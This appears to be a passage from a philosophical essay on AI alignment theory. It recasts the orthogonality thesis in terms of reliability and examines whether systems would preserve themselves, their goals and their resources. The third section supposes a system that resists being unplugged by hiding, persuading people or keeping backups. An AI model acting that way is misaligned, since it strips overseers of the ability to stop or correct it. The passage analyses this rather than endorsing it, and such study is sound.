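One reader of Grietzer's essay asked why a machine's excellence should resemble human virtue. If a machine's nature is to optimize, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which rules nothing out. If machines have some other kind of excellence, we don't know what it is. The reader concluded that we may have to give machines human virtues anyway, as the best substitute available. This weakens the claim that such virtues would come naturally to AI, but engineers could still try to train AI to have them. A machine that scored its actions only for honesty might also give too little weight to what happened to other people, so Grietzer's rule would need to include other virtues and a way to weigh them when they conflict.

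### Replacing "rational" with "reliable"

Suppose we ask only whether an AI system reliably produces certain outcomes, not whether it is instrumentally rational. The orthogonality thesis then becomes the claim that, for nearly any outcome, there could be a system that reliably produces it. This claim is at least as plausible as the original and doesn't depend on any view about norms. As the lorry example suggests, we can also still predict that a capable system with a badly chosen objective could do great harm.

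Whether the predictions about self-preservation and resources hold depends on the circumstances in which the system is reliable. An electric kettle reliably boils water but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it. If a system reliably produces its outcome even when people try to unplug it, it must have some way of dealing with them, such as hiding, persuading them or keeping a backup. This follows from the meaning of reliability in those circumstances, whether or not the system wants to survive. Reliability in ordinary use does not imply any such ability, however impressive the system's work is, so we would have to find out how it behaves when someone gets in its way.

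The same is true of goal preservation. A system that produces paperclips year after year must contain something that keeps it producing them, or must have set up something else that does. But it need not defend whatever keeps production going against its engineers. A clock that keeps good time, for example, doesn't resist when somebody moves its hands to the wrong time.

The biases Gallow describes do not carry over to real systems so easily, because they depend on Sia ranking every possible outcome and choosing the act with the highest expected value. A system following a stored policy can reliably go left without ranking anything. To apply Gallow's results to a real system, we would need evidence that its choices fit such a ranking and that it scores the future by its present desires.

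The prediction that a superintelligence would see that paperclips are not worth making, and so stop making them, assumes that the system responds to reasons for having one end instead of another. A system can reliably produce paperclips without responding to such reasons, so the prediction has no basis without that assumption.

Reliability also gives us no reason to expect that we could argue with such a system by pointing out its inconsistencies. If a friend tells Marian that she is about to lose the goal she has pursued all day, she may press the button or decide that the wall does not matter to her, but either way she treats the conflict as something to put right. A machine that had let its goal lapse in the same way might change its behaviour when told, but only if its engineers had built or trained it to use that kind of information.
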